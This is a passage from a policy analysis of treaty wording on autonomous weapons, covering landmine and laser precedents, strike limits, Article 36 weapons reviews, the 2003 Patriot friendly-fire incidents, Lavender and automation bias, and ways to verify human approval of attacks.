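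The treaty's definition of an anti-handling device limits the exemption because it covers only devices that react when someone tries to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it. According to Landmine Monitor's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Sensitive Antihandling Devices* (2006), many parties, the campaign and the ICRC concluded that a mine that a person can set off by an innocent act is an anti-personnel mine, whatever its label. On this view, the treaty bans a vehicle mine with a tripwire that a farmer could walk into.

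Landmine Monitor (2005), the campaign's research programme, lists 18 parties that had publicly supported the broad reading, including Norway, Canada and South Africa. But Denmark, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom held that the treaty doesn't apply to vehicle mines at all, even those with sensitive fuses. They argued that a mine should be judged by the requirement it was designed to fulfil, not by the consequence of the design. On this argument, an army could keep a tripwire mine if its order to the manufacturer specified vehicles. The word "designed" made this argument possible, and each government was free to act on its own reading.

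The definition worked better against armed groups that build their own mines, because it describes how a mine goes off, regardless of who made it. An ICRC paper on improvised mines points out that the definition doesn't distinguish factory-made mines from home-made ones. The negotiators had rejected a proposal to mention improvised devices because they thought the text already covered them.

Some governments have since used broader words in their own legislation. Canada's *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* and Zimbabwe's *Anti-Personnel Mines (Prohibition) Act* both cover mines "designed, altered or intended" to explode in this way. The word "altered" covers a vehicle mine that a soldier fits with a tripwire in the field.

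The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people copies much of the mine treaty's wording but adds "or used". This means that if an army used a weapon in a way that made people trigger it, the army couldn't defend the weapon by pointing to its original specification. A lawyer could still argue that "in such a manner to be triggered" implies intention, and that people had triggered the weapon by accident. Banning every weapon that a person could trigger would end that argument but would also ban nearly every autonomous weapon, because any sensor can give a wrong reading.

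### Lasers "specifically designed" to blind

The CCW's 1995 protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. But it exempts blindness caused incidentally by other military lasers, including those used against optical equipment. A government could field a laser that destroys gun sights, knowing that it may also blind soldiers nearby, and say that it designed the laser for the sights.

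The wording of the blinding-laser protocol is at least as easy to exploit as that of the mine treaty, yet the ICRC counts the protocol among the most successful weapons bans. It attributes the success to states banning the weapon before armies had fielded it. States also kept the lasers they wanted to use against equipment. A loosely worded ban can work if few governments want the weapon, but many want autonomous weapons and some already use them. If a treaty banned only weapons "specifically designed" to target people, a manufacturer could say that it had designed its drone to find heat sources.

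### One munition or ten

A numerical limit also has to specify what it applies to. Suppose a clause allows an autonomous weapon to search at most 50 square kilometres for at most one hour. One army sends a single munition to hunt trucks over 100 square kilometres for two hours, which breaks both limits. Another army complies by sending ten munitions that each search 49 square kilometres for 59 minutes.

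Every munition has one warhead. Suppose that the smaller, shorter search cuts each munition's chance of hitting a civilian truck from 4% to 2%, and that the munitions' errors are independent.

| | One munition | Ten munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched by each | 100 km² | 49 km² |
| Time in the air for each | 2 hours | 59 minutes |
| Within the limits for each weapon? | No | Yes |
| Total area, if the searches don't overlap | 100 km² | 490 km² |
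| Possible strikes | 1 | 10 |
| Average number of civilian trucks hit | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Chance of hitting at least one | 4% | 18% |

The limits make each munition safer, but the lawful operation is still five times as dangerous to civilian trucks as the unlawful one. All ten munitions would probably run the same software, so their errors wouldn't be independent. The average number of errors would stay at 0.2, but if one munition mistook a farm lorry for a military truck, several others might too.

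If the limits applied to each mission, ten separate searches would exceed them, because together they cover 490 square kilometres. But the commander could send all ten munitions over the same 49 square kilometres at the same time. The mission would stay within the limits on area and time, and the munitions could still make ten strikes. Only a cap on the number of strikes would prevent this, which is a good reason to restore the explicit cap that the Chair had dropped and not rely on "scale of operation".

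The commander could also divide the operation into ten missions, each with its own order and one munition. A cap for each commander, such as three strikes a day, would count these missions together, but the clause would have to specify the commander's rank. If the cap applied to each platoon leader, 30 of them could make 90 strikes a day along the same road, whereas applying it to the general above them would limit the entire division to three.

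A limit could instead apply to a place, for example by allowing no more than three autonomous strikes a day in any 50 square kilometres, whoever launches them. Such a limit would come closest to reflecting the danger to people who live there, but neighbouring units and allied armies would have to share their launch records during a battle, which they may be unwilling or unable to do.

A limit on each weapon or strike depends on what counts as one weapon or one strike. Under the Geneva definition, ten drones "operating together" may be a single system, so a limit on each system would cover the whole swarm. The owner could get ten separate allowances by switching off the links between the drones, although they would then be more likely to attack the same truck twice. The ICRC counts each engagement of a target as a separate attack, but it lets an army weigh the military advantage of several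 strikes together if they serve to destroy one composite target, such as an air-defence system with many radars. An army could use the same reasoning to count ten destroyed radars as one engagement.

A clause that avoided these problems would be longer than most drafters would like. It might limit each brigade to three autonomous munitions searching at any one time, limit their combined search area to 50 square kilometres, and count every object they strike separately towards a daily total.

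## How states review new weapons

A limit on where a weapon operates, how long it operates or what it targets does little good unless somebody checks that the weapon can stay within it. A government lawyer is often the first to check, during a weapons review, which is a legal examination of a new weapon before the armed forces field it.

### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. (The advocacy group Article 36 took its name from this provision.) A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances".

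A state can't field a weapon if the law would prohibit every use of it. If the law would prohibit only some uses, the reviewer has to restrict the weapon to the others. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon. The reviewer should allow it to attack only structures, or vehicles with nobody nearby, because burning people would cause unnecessary suffering.

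Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not every way soldiers might misuse it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the army says it plans to use the weapon. A drone that hunts trucks might pass review for use in empty desert but fail for use in towns.

The duty to review also covers means and methods of warfare. Buchan describes a means as equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects the ability to attack, and a method as the general way an army uses its weapons. Attacking with a swarm of AI-enabled drones is a method, so an army that already has an approved drone may need another review before it sends out fifty together.

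### Which states hold reviews

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States isn't, and it denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states without a treaty. It reviews weapons because its own defence department's policy requires it, and the department could change that policy by itself. It also has a practical reason to review them, since the law of war binds American forces anyway, and without a review the department could spend years developing a weapon its troops may not lawfully use.

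The ICRC argues that a duty to review weapons also follows from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Buchan partly agrees that Article 1 creates such a duty. He argues that it requires every state to review a weapon before fielding it, but not to conduct the earlier reviews that Article 36 requires during study and development.

By the usual estimate, fewer than 20 states are known to conduct reviews. Buchan repeats this figure in 2026 but takes it from The Strategist's 2019 article *Keeping up with conflict*, so the number may now be somewhat higher. The figure includes Israel and the United States, which are not parties to the treaty that requires reviews, so at most 17 or so parties, about one in ten, were known to be fulfilling the duty. Others may review weapons without announcing it, although SIPRI concluded that the vast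 majority of states have no review procedure.

### From the file to the approval

*Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) notes that international law doesn't prescribe a method for reviewing new weapons. Ministries have therefore devised their own, and *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes nine of these procedures, based on governments' answers to a questionnaire.

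A review starts with documents describing the weapon. German reviewers expect a full technical description that covers the weapon's intended use, actual effects and reliability, and any risks that remain when soldiers use it as intended. Belgium's review commission always asks for the manufacturer's description, and can run its own tests or rely on another state's results. Because manufacturers have an interest in a favourable result, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) recommend in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that ministries either keep the expertise to test suppliers' claims or hire an evaluator they trust. Britain conducts its own review even if another country's forces already use the weapon and have reviewed it.

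The reviewer then checks whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, and whether the weapon breaks a general rule, such as the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are harder to assess in advance because they depend on facts that only the commander will know, so the reviewer asks whether the weapon would make it harder to comply with them. Buchan imagines a robot vehicle with a machine gun that tells soldiers from civilians reliably at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less reliably otherwise. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which the vehicle works, rather than reject it.

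The reviewers generally work within the ministry that wants the weapon. In the Netherlands, a working group investigates, an advisory commission reaches an opinion by consensus, and the defence minister makes a decision that binds the armed forces. Belgium's commission only advises the chief of defence, who usually follows its advice. The Australian Department of Defence requires staff to involve its lawyers at every formal decision point in acquiring a weapon, and requires a legal review before the weapon enters service. In the United States, the armed services arrange their own reviews.

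Dutch reviewers can reject a weapon, approve it, or approve it with conditions that the armed forces must follow. They have approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. Australian reviewers may find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a page from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, quotes a US statement that lawyers review each new weapon and later review the specific operations that use it.

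| State | Source of the duty | What can reopen a review |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Defence department policy | A modification to the weapon |
| United Kingdom | Additional Protocol I | Any change in the system's use or capability |
| Australia | Additional Protocol I | A material modification |
| Netherlands | Additional Protocol I | A request, the reviewers' own initiative, or a date set in the approval |

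The British wording is the broadest because it covers a change of use. If an army moved a drone from the desert to a town without altering it, the British test would require another review, but a test based only on modification might not.

### How a clause reaches the reviewer

The review required by Article 36 covers only international law. Reviewers must therefore apply a human-control clause in a treaty that binds their state, but not one in a directive or a supplier's contract. If the Geneva talks produce only a political declaration, reviewers won't have to apply that either. A weapon could pass its legal review and still breach the ministry's own policy. Ministries can check policy separately, as the Pentagon does through senior approvals under Directive 3000.09.

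Buchan argues that a state must review its existing weapons again when its legal obligations change, as they would under a new treaty. Britain considers likely changes in the law when it reviews a weapon, while Belgium doesn't. Looking ahead can save money because a ministry can avoid developing a weapon that a treaty may soon ban.

The December 2025 Geneva draft prefaced a group of provisions, including one on reviews, with the words "in addition to their legal obligations". Human Rights Watch asked the expert group to delete the phrase because reviews are already a legal obligation for many states. Otherwise, a party to the Protocol might have cited the phrase as evidence that reviews were optional.

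### One munition under two wordings

Suppose an army bound by a treaty wants to buy a loitering munition to destroy mobile missile launchers. One version of the treaty requires the munition to search no more than 20 square kilometres, shut down within 30 minutes, and attack fewer than one in 100 of the civilian vehicles it encounters. The other version requires it to allow its commander to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

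The ministry carries out 80 test flights and jams satellite navigation during 20 of them. Every munition shuts down on time, and none attacks any of the 300 farm lorries and buses they encounter. But three of the jammed munitions stray outside the search area.

The reviewer can apply the first version almost directly to these results. The munition meets the time limit. If it attacked one in every 100 civilian vehicles it encountered, it would have about a 5% chance of encountering 300 without an error (0.99 to the power of 300), so its true error rate is probably lower. If it had attacked one vehicle, the testers would have needed about 473 encounters, with no second error, to be equally confident. The munition fails the area limit when jammed, so the reviewer could reject it, restrict it to places without jamming, or ask the manufacturer to make it shut down when it loses track of its position.

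For the second version, the tests show that a commander can mark a search area on a map and launch the munition in 15 seconds, but not whether 15 seconds is appropriate. It may be plenty for someone who spent the morning studying the ground but far too little for someone who has never seen it. Whether it is appropriate depends on the army's manual and training, which aren't part of the munition.

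Suppose the draft manual requires commanders to check images less than an hour old, and the reviewer approves the munition for that reason. If the army deletes the requirement a year later, a ministry that reopens reviews only when a weapon is modified would have no reason to review the munition again.

The reviewer can prevent this by making the image check a condition of approval. "Appropriate" judgement would then have a definite meaning for this munition. But the ministry could later withdraw the condition without amending the treaty, and people outside the ministry might never know it had existed.

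The first version of the treaty has a different weakness, because none of its limits concerns what the commander knows. A commander could obey them all and still launch the munition over a village without looking at an image of it. The general duty to take precautions would still apply, but a reviewer would have stronger grounds to object under the second version. A treaty could combine the numerical limits with a requirement to check recent images.

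### Australia's system of control

The reviewer's difficulty with "appropriate" judgement is part of a wider problem. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) describes a lack of policy connecting broad principles for military AI to measurable performance. Armed forces need a structure for applying the principles and a standard they can test.

Australia proposed such a structure, called a "system of control", in a 2019 paper for the Geneva expert group. It includes the controls that people apply throughout a weapon's life, not only at the moment of attack. These include design, testing, training and the orders that govern the weapon's use. The system is useful for the munition in the example because it covers the manual and the commander's training as well as the equipment.

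A ministry could excuse hurried launches by pointing to careful testing, as it could under the broad readings of "meaningful human control". To prevent this, each stage would need its own requirement. The Australian rule on involving lawyers is a good example, since an auditor can check whether staff consulted them at each formal decision. Such a rule is harder to write for training, but a ministry could require commanders to show in exercises that they can recognise launches they should refuse.

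### Performance outside the tests

Traditional testing works best when a weapon always responds the same way to the same conditions. Goussac and Boulanin explain that machine-learning systems are hard to verify by formal methods, so engineers rely on simulations and field tests, which only partly show how a system may fail. Engineers may also be unable to explain why a system fails.

A weapon can meet a limit on its average error rate while far exceeding that limit in some settings. Suppose a munition wrongly attacks 0.5% of the civilian vehicles it encounters on farmland and 10% of those in towns. If 95% of the test encounters take place on farmland, the average is just under 1%, and the munition meets a 1% limit. If an army then used it only in towns, the error rate would be ten times the limit.

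A limit on errors should therefore specify where and when it applies. The reviewer can also restrict the munition to the conditions it was tested in, although this may make it much less useful if the fighting moves elsewhere. Even then, an enemy might do something the tests didn't cover. Buchan mentions that an enemy could alter a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military vehicle.

### Software updates and systems that keep learning

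AI suppliers work much faster than traditional procurement. Goussac and Boulanin cite testimony from Palantir and Anduril representatives, who told a British parliamentary committee that AI product timelines are weeks or months. Under its 2023 Replicator initiative, the Pentagon tried to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Goussac and Boulanin found no public explanation of how the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI would work at that pace.

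The law requires a review of a "new" weapon but doesn't specify when an update makes a weapon new. Buchan would require another review only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel wouldn't count, but converting software from defending a state's own network to attacking an enemy's would. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service lives.

Frequent reviews can be very expensive. If a munition were updated every two weeks and needed another 300 test encounters each time, it would need 7,800 a year, most of them probably in simulation. A reviewer could reasonably reserve the full test for changes to target recognition or to the software that enforces the weapon's limits.

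Small changes can also add up. Twenty updates that each raise the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point would raise it by two points in total, even if none seemed material by itself. Comparing each update with the last version that passed a full review, instead of with the previous update, would reveal the cumulative increase.

A system that keeps learning during use is even harder to review, because its behaviour may change without an update. The reviewer could require the army to switch off learning once the weapon is in service. Otherwise, the approval may no longer apply to the weapon the army is using. Goussac and Boulanin suggest writing supply contracts that provide for repeated assessment and require suppliers to share the documents reviewers need.

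### Models that nobody bought as weapons

Software that helps an army choose targets may require a legal review even if a human orders every attack. Buchan argues that Israel's Lavender system, which marks people as suspected militants, is a means of warfare because it directly affects the army's ability to attack, while navigation software is not. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, Australia holds that cyber capabilities also need a review in some circumstances. But the American policy covers only weapons and weapon systems, so the Pentagon could conclude that software like Lavender doesn't need one.

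A general-purpose model can also go unreviewed if its use changes after purchase. When a ministry buys one for office work, its lawyers have no weapon to examine. If staff officers later use the model to rank targets, a review may become necessary. Buchan similarly thinks a state must review police surveillance software once it decides to use the software for military purposes. But the staff officers don't sign a new purchase contract, so it may not occur to anyone to tell the lawyers.

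A contract for "all lawful purposes" makes review harder because it doesn't specify the intended use, which reviewers need to know to decide what laws and tests are relevant. A directive could require staff to notify the reviewers before using any software to select or rank targets, however the ministry first acquired it.

States face a similar question about what to review when weapons are networked. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that a review of a missile system must cover any targeting sensor that is a critical part of it. Buchan would treat Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as a single weapon system, because an unbroken chain leads from detection to interception. Neither approach settles what to review in a network whose parts change from one attack to the next.

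A network with five sensors, four recognition programs and six types of munition has 120 possible combinations, and a sixth sensor would raise that to 144. A reviewer could approve a list of combinations and require the munitions to reject data from any other source. Testers could check that restriction, but the restriction would remove some of the flexibility that makes a network attractive.

### Whether reviews make new wording unnecessary

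Israel told an expert meeting in 2016 that reviews are "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful weapons. This view has merit because a reviewer can see test results that a negotiator in Geneva will never see, and can write conditions for one munition instead of a single limit for every weapon. The Netherlands attaches conditions to nearly every approval, which suggests that a review can be much more than a formality.

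A weapons review only applies existing law. If no rule requires a human to control each attack, a reviewer can't reject a weapon merely because it lacks that control. Reviewers could test more under a more precise treaty, so good reviews are as much a reason to clarify the wording as an alternative to doing so.

Relying on national reviews also leaves the decision with the state that wants the weapon. Article 36 (2016) objects that reviewers may look only for explicit bans and overlook broader humanitarian concerns, and that no international body oversees the reviews. Two states could review the same drone and reach opposite conclusions. According to the ICRC, other parties to the Protocol can ask a government about its review procedures, but it has no duty to share the results, even if a weapon fails the review.

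Governments rarely announce that a review has led them to reject a weapon. Lenient reviews could explain this, but so could early warnings like those in the Netherlands, where reviewers tell the requesting office if a decision is likely to be negative so that it can withdraw the weapon or submit a different one. A strict reviewer might therefore issue few formal rejections, so outsiders can't judge how strict reviewers are by counting rejections.

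Secrecy also keeps states from learning how others interpret the same words, so their reviews can't build the shared meaning of "meaningful human control" that Crootof expected. Governments have, however, begun to share their methods. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting that Australia convened in Geneva, the third such meeting since 2023, where officials described their national practices.

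*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), could make these comparisons more specific. It provides scenarios for using autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, both in wars between states and in other armed conflicts. A ministry can use them to train its lawyers, test its policies or support a weapons review. The scenarios come with questions about humanitarian law but no legal conclusions. According to UNODA, UNIDIR held four workshops with the scenarios during the expert group's last session.

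Two governments could work through the same scenario to find out whether they mean the same thing by "judgement", but a hypothetical case can't show how either reviewed a real weapon. For that, a government would have to publish at least the conditions it attached to its approval. It might publish a munition's permitted target types, maximum search time and last review date without revealing how its sensors work.

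## Checking whether a human decided

A weapons review can establish that a weapon lets a person decide, but not that anyone does so once soldiers are using it. An inspector has to infer that from outward signs. A log may show that an officer was at the console, the radio link worked and somebody pressed "approve" at 14:03:20. But a clause that requires judgement concerns whether the officer considered the target and could have refused it, and no log records that directly.

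An army can show outward signs of human control for years without anyone defining what human control means. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years' experience as a US Army psychologist and air-defence specialist. For roughly 20 of those years, automated air defences such as the Patriot missile system had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody ever clearly defined. Developers and users insisted that they met the requirement, even if this meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

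### One weapon with two modes

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this example to show that AI lacks a comparable measurement. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network reaches its outputs, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

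Human approval is even harder to detect than a warhead, because the same drone may be able to operate with or without it. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. An inspector couldn't tell which mode the crew uses by looking at the launcher.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warn in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, that if a semi-autonomous weapon can already find, track and prioritise targets, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. A remotely controlled vehicle with advanced sensors and computers might need only new software. They consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, and expect states to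 find the attempt far too intrusive. Even if an inspector read every line of code, the software could be replaced the next day. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, since inspectors could see whether a vehicle had a seat for a crew member, but it would also ban all remotely piloted armed drones.

They also argued that a state would struggle to hide the extensive testing that a powerful autonomous weapon needs. This is probably less true now than in 2013, because engineers can do much of the testing in simulation and small drones can carry capable recognition software.

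### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements.

The Tornado was returning to Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft didn't answer the battery's electronic query, probably because its transponder had lost power. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence and complied with their rules of engagement.

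A log of this engagement would look quite good, with a fully trained crew, a minute to think and a human decision to launch. But the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, and the crew couldn't see much of the surrounding air traffic because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

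In the second case, commanders had put their launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F/A-18. The records would include a human order just before the launch, although nobody had decided to shoot.

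An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who hadn't stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board, whose report Hawley quotes, also criticised that training and considered the Patriot too deadly for crews with so little preparation. Hawley considers an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew to be in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

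The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged the Patriot missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine Iraqi missiles caused damage or deaths. It still wanted more operator control, because the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, not a sky with some 41,000 friendly flights. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force reserved every Patriot firing decision for itself. Hawley says this was often too slow for ballistic missiles and effectively put the system out of action, though Iraq happened to fire no more of them.

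### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call reported on Lavender, a decision-support system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known militants. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said the resulting list once held as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew the system was only about 90% accurate. Meyer (2024) summarises these accounts in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* but says Fortune could not verify them.

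According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), officers didn't have to check thoroughly why the system had marked someone, or look at the underlying intelligence. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. An officer quoted in Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) said they did dozens of these checks a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

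At 20 seconds each, 100 approvals take 33 minutes. If one marked person in ten was not a militant, the officer had to find about ten mistakes in that time, and checking only that the person was male would miss every man marked by mistake. At five minutes each, the same 100 approvals would take 8 hours and 20 minutes. Checking all 37,000 people this way would take about 3,080 hours, which 20 officers could finish in four weeks. Five minutes may still be too little for a decision to bomb a home, but if the accounts are right, the army had time for a much better check than it made.

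The army rejects the accounts. In a statement to The Guardian, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI to identify terrorists. It adds that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This requirement doesn't quite contradict the officers, who were describing what happened in practice.

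The 20 seconds could also have been the last step after other people had done longer work. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, whose experiment with army cadets appears below, think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, suggests that if the checks were hurried, the likely causes were over-reliance on the software, pressure to approve many targets, and tiredness. The army's records of who opened which file, and for how long, would settle much of this, but outsiders don't have them.

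### What the experiments measured

Psychologists call one of these causes automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can lead people to follow the system's suggestions even when other information contradicts them.

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten more aircraft, with parts of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion, and the participant could switch answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing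 and training, and whether its advice was correct.

Participants switched 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those who knew most. So people may rely on AI more once they know a little about it, and less only once they know a lot. This may be a concern for armies that give their operators a one-hour briefing on AI.

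But switching didn't always show bias, because some of the advice was right. The participants were also barely better than chance at the task, identifying an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft correctly in practice, when guessing would have produced 2.5. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so we can't use the 23% to estimate how often a competent operator would give in to a machine.

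*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The switching rates are 6.5% for the cadets and 11.6% for the public group in the paper's text, but 14% and 23% in its summary tables. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched about 60% as often as the public group.

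The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases if it had been extensively tested and 4.6% if it was still in training, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging, since an operator ought to trust a tested system more. The researchers suggest that military education may be responsible but say they can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, compared with 52% for the public, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who do well in practice switch less.

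Neither experiment resembles a long shift. A participant made ten identifications and harmed nobody, while an Army general described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Better software may make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

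People can also err by ignoring the machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. Following the system would have saved everyone on board. A human made the decision to fire, so confirming that a human decided does not show that an attack was justified.

An inspector who counts refusals to detect nominal approval also needs to know the software's error rate. Suppose an operator approves 100 targets in a row. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all 100 targets were correct is about 0.003%, so the operator almost certainly approved at least one wrong target. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the chance is 13%, and the operator may have checked every target carefully.

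### Sealing the record of each attack

Since an inspector can't rule out a hidden autonomous mode, Gubrud and Altmann would check individual attacks afterwards. Their design is for a treaty that bans autonomous weapons, with narrow exceptions for defence, and permits remotely operated ones. It would work as follows:

1. The operator's console saves the video and data that the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
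2. Software computes a hash of this record, which is a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit.
3. A "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores the hash and the time of the command to fire.
4. A second glass box on the weapon records when it fired, and receives the hash from the console.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes at intervals, while the state keeps the full records.

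If somebody later had good evidence that a drone had attacked by itself, the organisation could ask for the record. An altered record wouldn't match its hash. If the weapon had fired before the command, the command couldn't have caused the shot.

The seal protects the record from later changes, but it doesn't guarantee that a person made the decision. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is hard to prove a command came from a particular person. A state might also feed the console false video before the seal is applied, or keep some drones off the register. A loitering munition would destroy its own glass box along with the target, so only the one at the console would remain.

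The record would still be very useful against nominal approval. If an operator had 20 seconds and one blurred image, the record would show that, and lawyers could argue about whether it was enough. For a weapon that a commander launches and can't recall, the record could preserve what the commander looked at before launch.

To take part, a state would have to register its remotely operated weapons, let foreign inspectors into its bases and hand over the codes. After a suspicious attack, it would also have to reveal at least part of the record. Stolen hashes would be gibberish to an enemy, as Gubrud and Altmann argue, but each comes with a time, and the times would show how often an army fires and when it is busiest. A full record could also reveal how well the army's sensors work, or become evidence in a war crimes trial. Senator Kelly's bill would require somewhat similar records for American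 weapons, without an international body to hold the seals. This avoids most of these objections but gives outsiders less assurance.

Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expect the possibility of proof after an attack to deter states from using banned weapons, with help from site inspections and national intelligence. This deterrence depends on somebody suspecting a particular attack and having the standing to ask about it.

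### Audits, demonstrations and delays

An audit after an incident can establish more than any routine inspection if the operating army cooperates. In the Tornado case, British investigators had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder, and statements from British and American witnesses. They wrote that they could not have formed such an accurate picture without the US Army's help. Yet the Defense Science Board, which was briefed on the Army's and the Air Force's own investigations, found there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

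For such an audit, an army must share its logs, its rules of engagement and its software's criteria, and give access to its crew. It might do this for an ally whose airmen it has killed by mistake. It would be far less willing to share this information with a rival, who could use the criteria to evade the radar, or with the victims' families, who could use them in court. Audits also begin only after somebody notices a mistake, so nobody investigates when an operator approves a target without looking and it turns out to be a tank.

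Inspectors could catch that operator through demonstrations. They might run an exercise with 200 proposed targets, 20 of them deliberately wrong, and count how many the crew rejects. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by showing images of weapons on the X-ray screen. The army would have to provide a working console, its current software and an ordinary crew. It may refuse because a rival would learn from the results which disguises work. If it agrees, it can send its best crew and change the software afterwards, so the test is more useful to an internal inspector who can arrive unannounced.

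A clause could also require a minimum time or minimum information for each approval. For example, the console might keep the "approve" button locked until the operator has opened the latest image and a minute has passed. Gubrud and Altmann would go further and require commanders to hold fire unless they can tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. If a defensive weapon is allowed to fire automatically, they would have it wait for a human decision for as long as safety allows. The Tornado case shows why a delay can help, and why a minute may not be enough for a crew with poor information.

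The 60-second minimum has to apply to the officer's time as well as to each target. Otherwise an officer could open ten targets together, wait one minute and approve them all, which leaves six seconds for each. A cap of 60 approvals an hour would prevent this, but the army would have to show its console logs to whoever checks compliance. The army might also refuse to publish the minimum, because the crew of a mobile missile launcher could then count on having at least 60 seconds to drive away.

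### What each observer could confirm

The table ranks six kinds of wording from easiest to hardest for outsiders to check, assuming that no treaty provides for sealed records.

| What the clause requires | Rival state | Ally | Court | Internal inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A physical limit, such as one warhead per munition | Sometimes, from captured weapons | Yes, by examining the weapon | Yes, with expert evidence | Yes |
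| A limit on time or area | Occasionally, by tracking a flight | If it sees the logs | If it can obtain the logs | Yes |
| A named officer who is responsible | Only if the state publishes the name or holds a trial | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Human approval of each target | No | If it sees the logs or shares the control room | If it can obtain the logs | Yes, as a recorded action |
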